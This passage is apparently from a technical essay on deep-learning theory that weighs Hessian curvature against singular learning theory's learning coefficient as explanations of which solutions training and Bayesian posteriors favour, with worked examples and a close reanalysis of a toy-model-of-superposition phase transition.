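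If the quieter noise is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the trace rises to 146. For very uneven noise, the trace grows in proportion to the ratio of the two standard deviations. The learning coefficient is 2 at every exact solution, because the matrix product has four entries that the weights can change independently.

Xu and colleagues tested the prediction on a three-layer linear network. With noise of 10 in one output and 0.1 in the other, their formula gives a trace of about 258, compared with a minimum of 12. Sharpness increased during training when the noise was uneven and settled at the minimum when it was even. Switching to full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step, stopped the increase. Small ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers also became sharper as the noise became less even, but the effect levelled off at extreme noise ratios, probably because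 training converges very slowly there.

The same thing may happen in language models, since a word like "the" is much easier to predict than most nouns. Xu and colleagues suggest this could explain sharpening in transformers, but their transformer experiments used synthetic data with artificial noise. Their theory also covers only small steps, and they acknowledge that larger steps might suppress the sharpening.

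### The step-size limit

Larger steps should matter because gradient descent with step size η cannot settle at a minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. Near a minimum, the slope at displacement s along a direction with curvature h is hs, so one step changes the displacement to (1 − ηh)s. The displacement shrinks only if h is below 2/η. At exactly 2/η the parameters jump back and forth across the minimum without getting closer, and above it each jump is larger than the last.

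In the two-output example with noise of 1 and 0.01, the largest eigenvalue at the solution with the least fluctuation is about 72, so gradient descent with steps larger than 0.028 cannot stay there.

The largest stable step size depends only on the most sharply curved direction, so the learning coefficient λ does not limit it in a comparable way. Multiplying the loss by 100 makes the largest stable step 100 times smaller but leaves λ unchanged. Adding 10,000 gently curved directions raises λ by 5,000 without affecting the largest stable step.

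On the curve ab = 1, the limit requires a² + b² to be less than 1/η. With η = 0.01, a can range from about 0.1 to 10. With η = 0.1 the range is 0.32 to 3.15, and with η = 0.4 it is 0.71 to 1.41. Above η = 0.5, even the balanced solution is unstable.

A run that begins just outside the stable range does not necessarily diverge. Hofmann describes a burst of oscillation in which the error in ab grows and changes sign at every step. The oscillation shrinks a² − b², which makes the valley less steep until the oscillation dies out. By then the weights are some way inside the stable range. With η = 0.45, the stable range ends at a curvature of 4.44, and Hofmann's approximate formula implies that a run starting at a curvature of 4.7 ends at about 4.3. The burst therefore leads to a flatter solution, but not to the flattest one, which has a curvature of 4.

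*Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (2021) had already proved a related result for factorising a number into two vectors. A large enough step size takes gradient descent to a more balanced solution, however close it starts to a badly unbalanced one. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) finds that near the largest step size at which gradient descent still converges, tiny changes in the starting point can change which solution it reaches.

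MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold*, extend the analysis to least-squares problems with any number of outputs. Close to the flattest solutions, and under some geometric conditions, gradient descent oscillates along the steepest direction while drifting along the set of solutions. The drift acts like gradient descent on the largest eigenvalue, with an effective step proportional to the square of the oscillation's size. If h is the largest eigenvalue at the flattest solutions, gradient descent with a step size just below 2/h reaches a solution that is not quite the flattest. At exactly 2/h it converges slowly to a flattest one, and just above 2/h it ends up alternating between two points on either side. One of their conditions is that the Jacobian has its maximum rank at every solution, which makes λ the same for all of them, so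 curvature alone determines the drift.

### Large networks at the limit

In large networks, the limit acts more as a cap on curvature than as a push towards flatness. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that under full-batch gradient descent with a fixed step size, the largest eigenvalue usually rises during training until it reaches 2/η and then stays near that value, while the loss oscillates from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. Measuring the largest eigenvalue directly takes too much compute for large language models, but *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) uses a substitute that takes less and reports the same phenomena in OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters.

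The ceiling is lower when training uses small batches. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, trace this to the same kind of oscillation. Ordinary progress on the loss raises the largest eigenvalue at some rate α. Oscillation along the steepest direction lowers it, at a rate proportional to the squared size of the oscillation. Random variation between batches makes the oscillation larger, so the two effects balance at a lower curvature. The predicted gap below 2/η is

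ηβσ²/(4α)

where β measures how strongly the oscillation reduces sharpness and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the steepest direction. Their experiments on image classifiers agreed with the formula. Noise here makes solutions flatter, whereas uneven label noise makes them sharper in the solvable model. The two results apply to different regimes, since the solvable model assumes steps small enough that training stays well away from the limit.

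Other training choices affect where the curvature settles. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) trained a fully connected ReLU network with η = 0.02 and a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 0.02. In the simple theory, the limit is 99.98, but the largest eigenvalue settled near 80. The run still oscillated as it would at the edge of stability, so a value below the theoretical limit does not guarantee stable training. The limit also changes with the optimizer. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies Muon, which makes the singular values of each weight update nearly equal. In a language model with 130 million parameters, a generalised measure of sharpness approached 2/η, but the loss stopped falling from one step to the next at a considerably lower effective curvature.

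When solutions have the same learning coefficient, curvature helps determine which one training reaches, but training does not always favour flatter solutions. Large steps exclude the sharpest solutions, while uneven label noise can favour sharper ones. Sharpness also often increases as training reduces the loss, until it reaches the limit set by the step size.

### Solutions that compute different functions

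A defender of the degeneracy account could reply that differences in curvature don't matter on the curve ab = t. All its solutions compute the same function, so a score that treats them equally is arguably the better one. This reply works for any set of solutions that differ only by rescaling the weights, but not for solutions that make different predictions on new inputs.

One of Hofmann's other examples can be read this way. A neuron computes v·tanh(wx), where x is the input and v and w are weights, and it trains on one example with input 1 and target 1. With half the squared error as the loss, every solution has v = 1/tanh(w) and λ = ½. The curvature is lowest, at 0.83, when w is about 1.22. It approaches 1 as w grows and the tanh saturates, so that the neuron's output barely responds to the input.

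With a step size of 2.2, the curvature limit is 0.91, so the solution at w = 1.22 is stable and the one at w = 3, which has a curvature of 0.99, is not. Both fit the training example exactly, but for an input of 0.5 the solution at w = 1.22 predicts 0.65 and the one at w = 3 predicts 0.91.

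## How the preferred solution changes with the amount of data

The last two sections varied the learning coefficient and the sharpness one at a time. Most pairs of solutions differ in both. If the solution with the lower learning coefficient is also sharper, which one the posterior concentrates around can depend on n, the number of examples.

### A steep valley and a gentle bowl

Suppose two minima have equal loss. Minimum A is a steep valley, with curvature 10,000 in one direction and a perfectly flat floor in the other, so λ = ½. Minimum B is a gentle bowl with curvature 1 in both directions, so λ = 1. Each is at the centre of its own square, where both coordinates run from −1 to 1, and the prior is uniform over the two squares.

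The excess loss around A is ½ × 10,000x². The integral of e^(−n × loss) is therefore the area of a bell curve across the valley times the valley's length, which is 2:

A: 2 × √(2π/(10,000n)) ≈ 0.050/√n

Around B the integral is the product of two bell curves:

B: 2π/n ≈ 6.3/n

The prior density cancels in the ratio, so B has about 125/√n times as much posterior mass as A. With 100 examples, B has 12.5 times as much mass as A. The two are equal when √n is 125.3, or n is about 15,700. With a million examples, A has 8 times as much mass as B. The trace and the largest eigenvalue rank B first at every n, while λ always ranks A first, so each measure identifies the preferred solution correctly for only part of the range.

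The valley's length matters as well as its steepness. If A has curvature h and length ℓ, and B has curvature k in both directions, the switch comes at

n = 2πh/(k²ℓ²)

Raising A's curvature to a million delays the switch until 1.57 million examples, as does shortening the valley from 2 to 0.2. Measuring the Hessian at the bottom of the valley does not reveal the valley's length.

A larger network does not necessarily switch later. If Δλ is the gap in learning coefficients and Δc is the opposing gap in the terms that do not grow with n, the switch happens at n = e^(Δc/Δλ), which depends only on the ratio of the two gaps. A thousand independent copies of A and B would still switch at n = 15,700, but much more abruptly. By n = 16,000, the copies of A would have about 10,000 times as much mass as the copies of B.

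At equal loss, the leading terms of Watanabe's formula cannot explain this switch from a higher λ to a lower one, because they favour the lower λ from the start. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* about networks that first memorise their training data and later find a simpler solution with equal loss. The formula's lower-order terms can explain such a change, but the usual tradeoff between loss and λ does not.

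### When the dimension is unclear

In the example above, every curvature is either substantial or exactly zero, so the number of directions that count is clear. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, want to know the volume of a low-loss region itself over the full range of tolerances, not only the exponent with which it shrinks. They argue for this partly because Hessian spectra in real networks look roughly like power laws. The eigenvalues tail off with no clear gap between large and negligible ones, so the dimension is not sharply defined and the overall scale of a basin can matter as much as its dimension.

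Two hypothetical minima, P and Q, show how strong this effect can be. They have equal loss. The curvatures at P are 1/i² for i from 1 to 3,000, those at Q are 4/i² for i from 1 to 2,000, and all other directions are flat. Every parameter has a normal prior with variance 1, centred on the minimum, so a direction of curvature h adds ½ log(1 + nh) to the free energy. This term is close to zero until nh approaches 1.

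| Minimum | λ | Directions with nh of at least 1 at n = 10⁶ | Free energy at n = 10⁶, apart from loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,403 |
| Q | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,259 |

With a million examples, P is ahead by 857, although λ log n alone would put Q ahead by about 6,900. P leads because that many examples hardly constrain two thirds of its curved directions. Q doesn't overtake P until n is about 90 million, even though the curvatures differ by a factor of only 4 wherever both are nonzero.

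### Estimating local volume

Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network, which they call the anchor. They pick a random direction in parameter space and search for the distance r at which a cost function first exceeds a cutoff. The neighbourhood they measure contains every point they can reach from the anchor in a straight line without crossing the cutoff. In N dimensions, its volume is proportional to the average of rᴺ over all directions.

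They mainly measure how differently the anchor and the altered network behave by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their output probabilities. They also replace ordinary volume with probability under the normal distribution that sets a network's initial weights, because ordinary volume would be infinite when some weights have no effect on the outputs (in one dataset of handwritten digits, certain pixels are never used).

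The exponent N makes the average hard to estimate. In a network with a million parameters, a direction that is 1% longer contributes about 10^4,321 times as much to the average. A few very long directions can therefore hold nearly all the volume, and random sampling almost never finds them. Scherlis and Belrose show that for an ellipsoid, the estimate from a typical sample depends on the harmonic mean of the squared axis lengths, while the true volume depends on the geometric mean. If 500 axes have length 1 and another 500 have length 10, a typical sample underestimates the volume by a factor of about 10^352.

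Scherlis and Belrose's remedy is to sample flat directions more often and then correct the average for the uneven sampling. They find those directions using the squared gradients that Adam, a common optimizer, already records. The resulting estimate may still be far too small, but the chance that it is too large by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m, so they can treat a larger estimate as a better one. By that test, using the full Hessian to find the long directions in a small network worked surprisingly little better than uniform sampling, while using the Hessian's diagonal entries worked much better.

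For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated chance of randomly drawing a network within 0.01 nats of the trained one is one in 10^360,000,000. Local volume fell as training went on. Another experiment compared ordinary training of an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters to "poisoned" training, which rewards bad performance on a held-out set. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of the run. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's at about 30,000 steps, when its losses on the validation images and the poison set also diverged sharply.

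These results fit the idea that networks which generalise badly occupy less of parameter space, but they do not show whether curvature or degeneracy is responsible. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff ε, the volume shrank roughly as ε^(N/2), as it would if the cost function curved upward in every direction. The learning coefficient is at most N/2, and estimates in trained networks fall below that. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that KL divergence may be less degenerate than the training loss, or that the flat directions do not show up because the normal prior cuts them short.

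The sampling method probably contributes. A random line through a minimum almost always has some component in a steep direction, so the loss rises quadratically along it and r is proportional to √ε. r^N then scales as ε^(N/2), even at a highly degenerate minimum, unless the sample includes one of the rare flat lines. The estimator may therefore be reasonable for comparing sizes at one cutoff but poor for measuring λ.

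EleutherAI, the research group where both authors worked, no longer plans to pursue research on local volume. The method did worse than rival methods at detecting deliberately misaligned models and anomalous inputs. The group also got negative results when it used local volume to study which solutions networks are biased towards.

### Basins that shrink as data arrive

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, studied the effect of the amount of data more directly by training networks on different fractions of a dataset and then measuring all of them using the loss on one chosen fraction. They defined the basin as the region where this loss was below 0.1 (0.01 for modular arithmetic).

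Networks trained on 60 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and networks trained on all 60,000 fitted those 60 images equally well. Measured on the 60 images, the networks trained on less data had much larger basins, but they were far less accurate on new images, at 67.5% against 97.7%. As more images were added, the large basins shrank faster than the small ones, until the networks trained on less data no longer fitted the images and those trained on all 60,000 had the largest basins left. The same pattern held on other image datasets.

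It broke down in two other tasks, a spiral-shaped classification problem and arithmetic modulo 97. There, networks trained on enough data had smaller basins than networks trained on still more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins could together outweigh a few large ones. They also note that the differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

The absolute volumes are surely far too small, because they come from the simple form of the volume estimator, with 500 random directions. The ranking on MNIST is more reliable, because random steps away from the low-data networks went further than any step away from the full-data ones.

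But this effect differs from the switch between A and B, where the loss function stayed the same and more data tightened the tolerance to about 1/n. Fan and colleagues kept the tolerance fixed, so a basin's size could change only because new examples changed the loss function. In real training, both the tolerance and the loss function change. The experiment shows that which basin is largest depends on the data. However, a basin can shrink because of higher curvature, fewer flat directions or a higher loss at its centre, and the estimator does not distinguish between these causes.

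### When the losses differ

Liam Carroll's *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam’s Razor* uses a model with a single parameter w between −2 and 2. Its excess loss has two minima, and is about 16(w + 1)² near w = −1, where λ = ½, and about 4(w − 1)⁴ near w = 1, where λ = ¼. Both minima fit perfectly, though competing solutions usually differ in loss. The posterior puts more probability near the fourth-power minimum for every number of examples n. The bell-curve integral and its fourth-power counterpart give a probability ratio of about 2.9n^(1/4), which is about 9 at n = 100.

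Carroll then raises the loss at w = 1 by 0.1, making this solution slightly wrong. The posterior still prefers it until n is about 17, and prefers the accurate solution for all larger n.

The degeneracy account gives a formula for such switches. Let one solution be simple but inaccurate, and the other accurate but with a higher learning coefficient. Write ΔL for the loss gap and Δλ for the gap in λ, both positive. Keeping only the first two terms of Watanabe's formula, the free energies are equal when nΔL = Δλ log n, or

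n/log n = Δλ/ΔL

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) use this in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* to predict posterior phase transitions, in which most of the posterior mass moves from one region of parameter space to another. Because n/log n rises with n for n above 3, a smaller loss gap means the switch happens at a larger n.

The curvature account has its own version. If both minima have full-rank Hessians, they have the same λ, and the log n terms in the Laplace formula cancel. Let the less accurate minimum be the flatter one, and write G for half the difference in log det H. The free energies are then equal when nΔL = G, or

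n = G/ΔL

The degeneracy formula fails on Carroll's example. Δλ/ΔL is 0.25/0.1 = 2.5, but n/log n is never below 2.72 for n above 1, so the formula predicts that the accurate solution is preferred from the start, with no switch. The actual switch at n = 17 comes from constants that the formula leaves out, and Carroll concedes in a footnote that the asymptotic formulas are inadequate for this example at low n. The formula's relative error shrinks only slowly as the loss gap narrows. If the two minima keep their shapes and the gap is 0.001, the formula puts the switch at 1,900 examples and the integrals put it at 3,100. At a gap of 0.000001, the formula puts it at 3.8 million and the integrals at 4.9 million.

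Chen and colleagues had less trouble with constants in their toy network, whose solutions form polygons. For one pair of solutions, the formula without a constant predicted a switch at 327 examples, and adding a constant moved the prediction to 380. But their constant included only the prior density at each solution, not the curvature. Carroll and colleagues assume that all the lower-order terms cancel, but say this may not hold, especially when n is small.

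### Telling the two formulas apart

Suppose an experimenter sees the posterior move between two solutions with Δλ = 2 and G = 20. The table gives the switch each account would predict from its own term alone.

| Loss gap ΔL | Switch by degeneracy | Switch by curvature | ΔL × n by degeneracy | ΔL × n by curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 200 | 9.0 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 1,460 | 2,000 | 14.6 | 20 |
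| 0.001 | 19,800 | 20,000 | 19.8 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 248,000 | 200,000 | 24.8 | 20 |
| 0.00001 | 2.98 million | 2.0 million | 29.8 | 20 |

The two predictions nearly coincide at a loss gap of 0.001 because log n is then about 10, so Δλ log n is almost the same as G. They differ at large loss gaps, but n is then too small for either formula to be reliable. Of the gaps in the table, only 0.00001 gives a clear difference at a sample size where the formulas could be trusted.

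At a gap of 0.001, an experiment could not distinguish the predictions in practice. They differ by about 215 examples, but it takes about 5,000 examples for the odds to go from ten to one for the inaccurate solution to ten to one against it. The switch also happens at a different n in each dataset. If the accurate solution is exactly right, the loss difference varies from example to example with a standard deviation of about √(2ΔL), or 0.045 here, which is enough to move the switch by roughly 7,000 examples either way. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of the difference between the predictions would require averaging about 17,000 datasets. At a gap of 0.00001, about 12 datasets would be enough.

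If both gaps are real, their contributions add, and at a loss gap of 0.001 the switch comes at about 41,000 examples. That switch looks easier to recognise, but the free energy also contains the prior density, the lengths of any flat valleys and other constants that nobody has measured in a large network. With suitable values for these, it can fit any single transition.

A series of transitions would be more informative. If only curvature matters, multiplying the observed switch point by the loss gap should give the same number for every transition. If degeneracy matters, the product should rise by Δλ each time log n rises by 1, whatever the constants are. This test requires Δλ and the constants to stay the same while the loss gap changes by several orders of magnitude, but most changes to the data or the network would alter all three.

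Successive transitions within one network are easier to find but harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues show that, if constant terms are ignored, each transition must reduce the loss by less per unit increase in λ than the one before, because n/log n keeps rising. The curvature formula implies the same pattern for log det H, so observing it would not distinguish the two accounts.

### Energy and entropy

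The curvature version of this trade-off came first in deep learning. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, compared learning to a physical system that balances low energy against high entropy. Energy is the training loss. The entropy of a minimum is

s = −(1/(2d)) log det H

where d is the number of parameters. A wide minimum has high entropy. Leaving out the prior, their free energy per example is L − (d/n)s, so d/n, the number of parameters per example, takes the place of temperature. Multiplying by n gives nL + ½ log det H, the Laplace formula without the terms that are the same for every full-rank minimum. Their switch point is therefore the curvature formula above.

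Their new step is to let n and d grow together at a fixed ratio, so the entropy term grows as fast as the loss term and curvature never becomes negligible. Their example is image recognition with about 10 million images and 100 million parameters, which makes the temperature 10. If every curvature at one minimum is half that at another, the wider minimum has 0.35 more entropy, and the formula ranks it higher unless its loss is at least 3.5 higher per example. A network that guesses at random among ten classes has a loss of only 2.3. Taken literally, the formula would rank that network above a perfect one if the guessing network's minimum had half the curvature.

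Their main experiment did not test the trade-off between energy and entropy, because its solutions could differ only in entropy. They trained a network with 1,320 parameters to tell aeroplanes from cars, using only 500 images so that every solution would fit perfectly. Over 50 runs, stochastic gradient descent found solutions with higher entropy, on average, than gradient descent without noise or with uncorrelated noise. Solutions with higher entropy also tended to make fewer errors on new images.

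A later version of the analogy, *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025), ties the temperature to the learning rate and defines entropy as the spread of the weights that training visits. The preferred solution could then change with the learning rate as well as with the amount of data.

### How far the Laplace objection reaches

The standard objection to Zhang and colleagues is that the Laplace approximation does not apply to neural networks. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, argue that dividing by the determinant of the Hessian is inappropriate for such degenerate models. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) calls the approximation "egregiously inappropriate" for them, while noting its renewed popularity in Bayesian deep learning. Chen and colleagues explicitly criticize Zhang and colleagues' paper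 on these grounds and offer Watanabe's formula as the correct description of the energy–entropy competition.

The objection is decisive against the formula as written, because a single zero eigenvalue makes the entropy infinite. Zhang and colleagues knew this, and wrote that flat minima need a full analysis of basin volume. In their experiment, about 10% of the eigenvalues were slightly negative, so they used the most negative one as a guide to numerical error and ignored every eigenvalue smaller in magnitude.

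This repair works only if the minima being compared have the same number of remaining eigenvalues. Each remaining eigenvalue also adds ½ log n to the free energy, a term the entropy omits. With 500 examples, the repaired score therefore leaves out the 31 that ten extra curved directions add to the free energy.

Sometimes, though, the solutions have the same number of nonzero eigenvalues. Zhang and colleagues also studied linear networks with one output and fewer examples than inputs, where this number equals the number of examples whichever perfect solution training reaches. These solutions are minimally singular and share the same λ, so the objection hardly applies, and curvature belongs in the comparison as part of the constant term. Entropy did correlate with accuracy on new data in these networks, but mostly because high entropy went along with small weights. When training started with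 badly unbalanced layers, that correlation weakened, while the correlation between accuracy and the total size of the weights did not.

The Laplace formula would have a separate problem even if no eigenvalue were zero. Suppose that every curvature is 1 and that the loss also contains a small fourth-power term, c|w|⁴, where |w| is the distance from the minimum. In the posterior, each parameter has a variance of about 1/n, so |w|² is about d/n and the extra term adds roughly cd²/n to the free energy. For a fixed network, this contribution vanishes as n grows. But if the ratio of parameters to examples, d/n, is fixed, it grows in proportion to d, as the entropy term does, so it is too large to omit.

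Replacing the determinant with λ does not solve this, because Watanabe's formula also describes the limit where n goes to infinity while the network stays the same size. The formula is not guaranteed to be accurate for a network with ten parameters per example.

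## A measured posterior transition in a toy model of superposition

The posterior transitions in the last section came from formulas. Chen and colleagues tested one by sampling a network's posterior at many values of n. Their network is small enough to derive the exact loss and learning coefficient of its main solutions, so each term of the prediction can be checked.

### A network whose solutions are polygons

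Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has hidden units. The toy model of superposition, from 2022, shows this in a very simple setting. Chen and colleagues use a version with six inputs, two hidden units and six outputs that must reproduce its input. Each example has one active feature, chosen at random, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error summed over the outputs and averaged over examples.

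Each feature has two weights, which form an arrow in the plane. The network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the six arrows and b contains six biases. When feature i is active with value μ, output j is the ReLU of μ times the dot product of arrows i and j, plus bias j. Output i should equal μ and the other five should be zero. Arrows interfere when they are less than 90° apart. At wider angles, their dot product is negative and the ReLU removes it. A negative bias reduces the interference but also distorts the feature's own output.

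Six arrows cannot all be at least 90° apart in a plane, so the network cannot reconstruct all six features perfectly. Chen and colleagues found 18 families of critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero, and the low-loss ones are regular polygons. In the 6-gon, all six arrows have the same length and point to the corners of a hexagon. In the 5-gon, five arrows form a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth feature. Ignoring it adds 1/18, or 0.056, to the loss. A variant, the 5⁺-gon, lowers the loss by 1/144 by setting the ignored feature's bias to 1/12, so that the network always outputs that feature's average value.

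| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The learning coefficients can be found by counting flat and curved directions. The network has 18 parameters, twelve weights and six biases. Rotating all the arrows together leaves every dot product unchanged, so one direction is always flat. At the 6-gon the loss rises quadratically in the other 17 directions, so λ is 17/2. At the 5-gon, the unused arrow can be any sufficiently short vector and its bias any sufficiently negative number, since the sixth output stays at zero. That frees three more parameters and leaves 14 curved directions, so λ is 14/2. The 5⁺-gon lacks this freedom, because its sixth bias must be exactly 1/12 and its sixth arrow must have length zero.

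All three solutions are minimally singular. The 5⁺-gon has the same λ as the 6-gon and a higher loss, so the main comparison is between the 5-gon and the 6-gon.

### Sampling the posterior

Chen and colleagues gave every parameter a normal prior with variance 1. For each n they generated ten datasets, and for each dataset they ran six Markov chains, which visit regions of parameter space in proportion to their posterior mass. After thinning, this gave 3,000 samples per dataset. They classified each sample by how many of the six arrows had tips at corners of the outline around all six, and by how many biases were positive.

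The free energy formula predicted a switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at about 600 examples. In the samples, the 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between 600 and 700.

Daniel Murfet, one of the paper's authors, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that before this result it had been reasonable to doubt whether such transitions happen even in toy systems, because the theory does not supply the lower-order terms, which could have prevented the transitions.

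The experiment works only for a limited range of dataset sizes. Below about 400 examples, the posterior is so spread out that many samples lie far from any known polygon, and 4-gons with high loss start to appear. Chen and colleagues warn against reading much into the results there. At 4,000 examples, most chains stayed close to where they had started, so the proportions mainly reflected the starting points. Between these extremes, the authors inspected clusters of samples at 500, 700 and 1,000 examples and confirmed that they were the polygons in question.

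### Reconstructing the prediction

The predicted switch is the n at which the 6-gon's advantage in loss equals its disadvantage in everything else:

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

The left side is the loss gap times n, and 1.5 is the gap in λ. The constant 2.75 comes from the prior, which penalises large weights. Half the squared length of the parameter vector is 6.38 at the 6-gon and at least 3.62 at the 5-gon. The solution is n = 601. Without the constant it would be 445, so the prior accounts for about a quarter of the predicted value.

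However, Chen and colleagues' equation appears to be missing a factor of ½. They define the probability of an example as proportional to e^(−½ × squared error), so the loss in the free energy should be half the squared error, but their table and equation use the full squared error. Restoring the ½ moves the predicted switch to 1,317 examples, twice the observed value. The discrepancy matters unless their code differed from their appendix, which describes the sampler as using the probability with the ½.

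The constant is also incomplete, because it omits two other effects that do not vanish as n grows.

One is the size of the curvatures, which enters the Laplace formula through the ½ log h terms. Every curvature h at these polygons is below 1 once the ½ is included, so these terms are negative and the 6-gon's three extra directions contribute less than 1.5 log n. Differentiating the closed-form loss twice at each polygon gives a total correction of −4.3.

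The other is how freely the 5-gon's unused parameters can vary. The sixth arrow must be no longer than about 0.24 to 0.30, depending on its direction, or it will activate other outputs, and its bias must be negative enough to keep the sixth output at zero. Only about 1.4% of the prior probability for these three parameters satisfies both conditions. In the limit of large n, this restriction raises the 5-gon's free energy by 4.3 units. At 650 examples the increase is closer to 2.9, because the loss rises slowly just outside the allowed region and the arrow can lie slightly beyond it.

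The table adds up these terms at 650 examples, in the middle of the observed range. Positive numbers favour the 5-gon.

| Term | 6-gon's free energy minus 5-gon's |
|---|---|
| Loss, with the ½ | −6.7 |
| Three extra curved directions, 1.5 log n | +9.7 |
| Prior density at the polygon | +2.8 |
| Sizes of the curvatures | −4.3 |
| Limited room for the 5-gon's unused parameters | −2.9 |
| Total | −1.4 |

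The total should be about zero at the switch. A value of −1.4 means the 6-gon is already ahead by about four to one, and the terms balance at a little under 500 examples. That is reasonably close to the observed switch, given that the quadratic approximation is rough at this n because the posterior is still wide. Leaving the ½ out of the loss makes the same calculation put the 6-gon ahead by roughly a thousand to one at 650 examples.

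The close match between 601 and the observed range seems to be partly luck, because restoring the ½ more than doubles the prediction and including the missing constants then lowers it by even more. The observed switch is good evidence that the posterior trades loss against the number of constrained parameters, but it doesn't measure the coefficient of log n well, because a switch at 650 examples determines only the sum of all the terms other than loss, which is 6.7 with the ½ or 13.4 without it.

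### Which curvature scores could have predicted it

Both polygons are minimally singular, so a curvature account that counts nonzero eigenvalues predicts the same 1.5 log n as singular learning theory, and this experiment cannot distinguish between the two accounts. Other curvature scores behave differently. The values below are for the full squared error.

| Score | 5-gon | 6-gon |
|---|---|---|
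| Half the Hessian rank | 7 | 8.5 |
| Trace | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| Log of the product of nonzero eigenvalues | −16.4 | −22.8 |

The 5-gon is flatter by about a fifth, whether measured by the trace or the largest eigenvalue. Both measures agree with λ that the 5-gon is simpler, but neither provides a rule for weighing flatness against loss, so neither implies a switch at any particular n.

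The product of the nonzero eigenvalues gives the opposite ranking. It is smaller at the 6-gon because the 6-gon has three more nonzero eigenvalues, most of them well below 1. The 6-gon also has the lower loss. The repaired entropy score of Zhang and colleagues combines only the loss and this product, so it would rank the 6-gon first at every n and fail to predict the switch.

So the experiment counts against one version of the curvature account. But it supports the full Laplace formula, applied to the curved directions, as much as it supports Watanabe's formula. Higher-order degeneracy plays no part in the switch, because the loss at these two polygons is either quadratic or exactly flat along each direction.

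In a 4-gon, neighbouring arrows are exactly 90° apart, so a small movement can turn interference on or off, and the second derivatives of the loss depend on the direction of approach. The loss is therefore not analytic there, and Watanabe's formula does not strictly apply. For a version of the network with five features, Chen and colleagues list four possible values of λ for the 4-gon, from 4 to 5.5, one for each kind of approach. Sampling still showed a switch from the 4-gon to the 5-gon. But with the paper's loss values and prior constants, the predicted switch point ranges from about 190 to 380 examples depending on which λ is used, so this is a weaker test than the one with six features.

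### The same polygons in training

Chen and colleagues also trained the six-feature network by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples. They started one set of runs close to a 4-gon, so that training would pass through high-loss solutions, and a second set of 400 runs from posterior samples drawn at n = 100. The loss tended to stay level for long periods and then drop suddenly, and the plateaus matched the losses of the known polygons.

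Most of the 30 seeds in the first set produced no sudden drop in loss. Among the runs that moved between polygons, the longest sequence went from a 4-gon with one inactive corner to a 4-gon with none, then to the 5-gon and then the 5⁺-gon. The other sequences stayed among the 4-gons, as inactive outputs became active again. At each step the loss fell and the estimated learning coefficient rose.

The estimates were good enough to order most of the solutions. They were 7.7 for the 5-gon (exact value 7), 9.9 for the 5⁺-gon (8.5) and 9.0 for the 6-gon (8.5), with standard deviations of about 0.6 to 1.3. Solutions with high loss needed much smaller sampling steps, because with larger steps the sampler moved to a solution with lower loss and the estimate came out negative.

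No run went from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the clearest switch in the posterior. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two regions may be far apart or separated by a high-loss barrier, or that the move is possible but very unlikely at any one step.

A more specific reason is that the flat directions that give the 5-gon its low λ can also trap gradient descent there. If the sixth arrow is short enough and its bias negative enough, their gradient is exactly zero on every training example, so even the noise in stochastic gradient descent cannot move them. The runs that continued to the 5⁺-gon must have reached the pentagon before the sixth output was zero on every training example. A posterior sampler can still move freely through this region and eventually leave it.

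### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Based on these runs, Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior also switches between the same two solutions at some n. The reverse need not hold, since the posterior switches from the 5-gon to the 6-gon but training did not make that move in these runs.

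Training reduces the loss, so the leading terms of the free energy imply that such a switch exists if the learning coefficient λ rises. A training transition in which both the loss and λ clearly fell would be evidence against the hypothesis, but the authors found none. They judged the evidence consistent with the hypothesis for every observed transition except two among the 4-gons, where the switch would occur at an n too small for the formula to be reliable.

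The hypothesis requires only that the two solutions swap places in the posterior's ranking, not that either holds most of the mass. The move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon is an example. By the paper's formula, the 5⁺-gon overtakes the 5-gon at about 1,600 examples, long after the 6-gon has overtaken both. Yet training made this move with 1,000 examples, where the formula still favours the 5-gon by about 30 to one. The hypothesis concerns which moves are possible, not whether training makes them at the number of examples where the ranking changes.

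A rise in λ at each step would also not be evidence for degeneracy in particular. The exact values of λ in a network like this one come from counting curved directions, so a rise in Hessian rank would have the same implication.

### Replications and extensions

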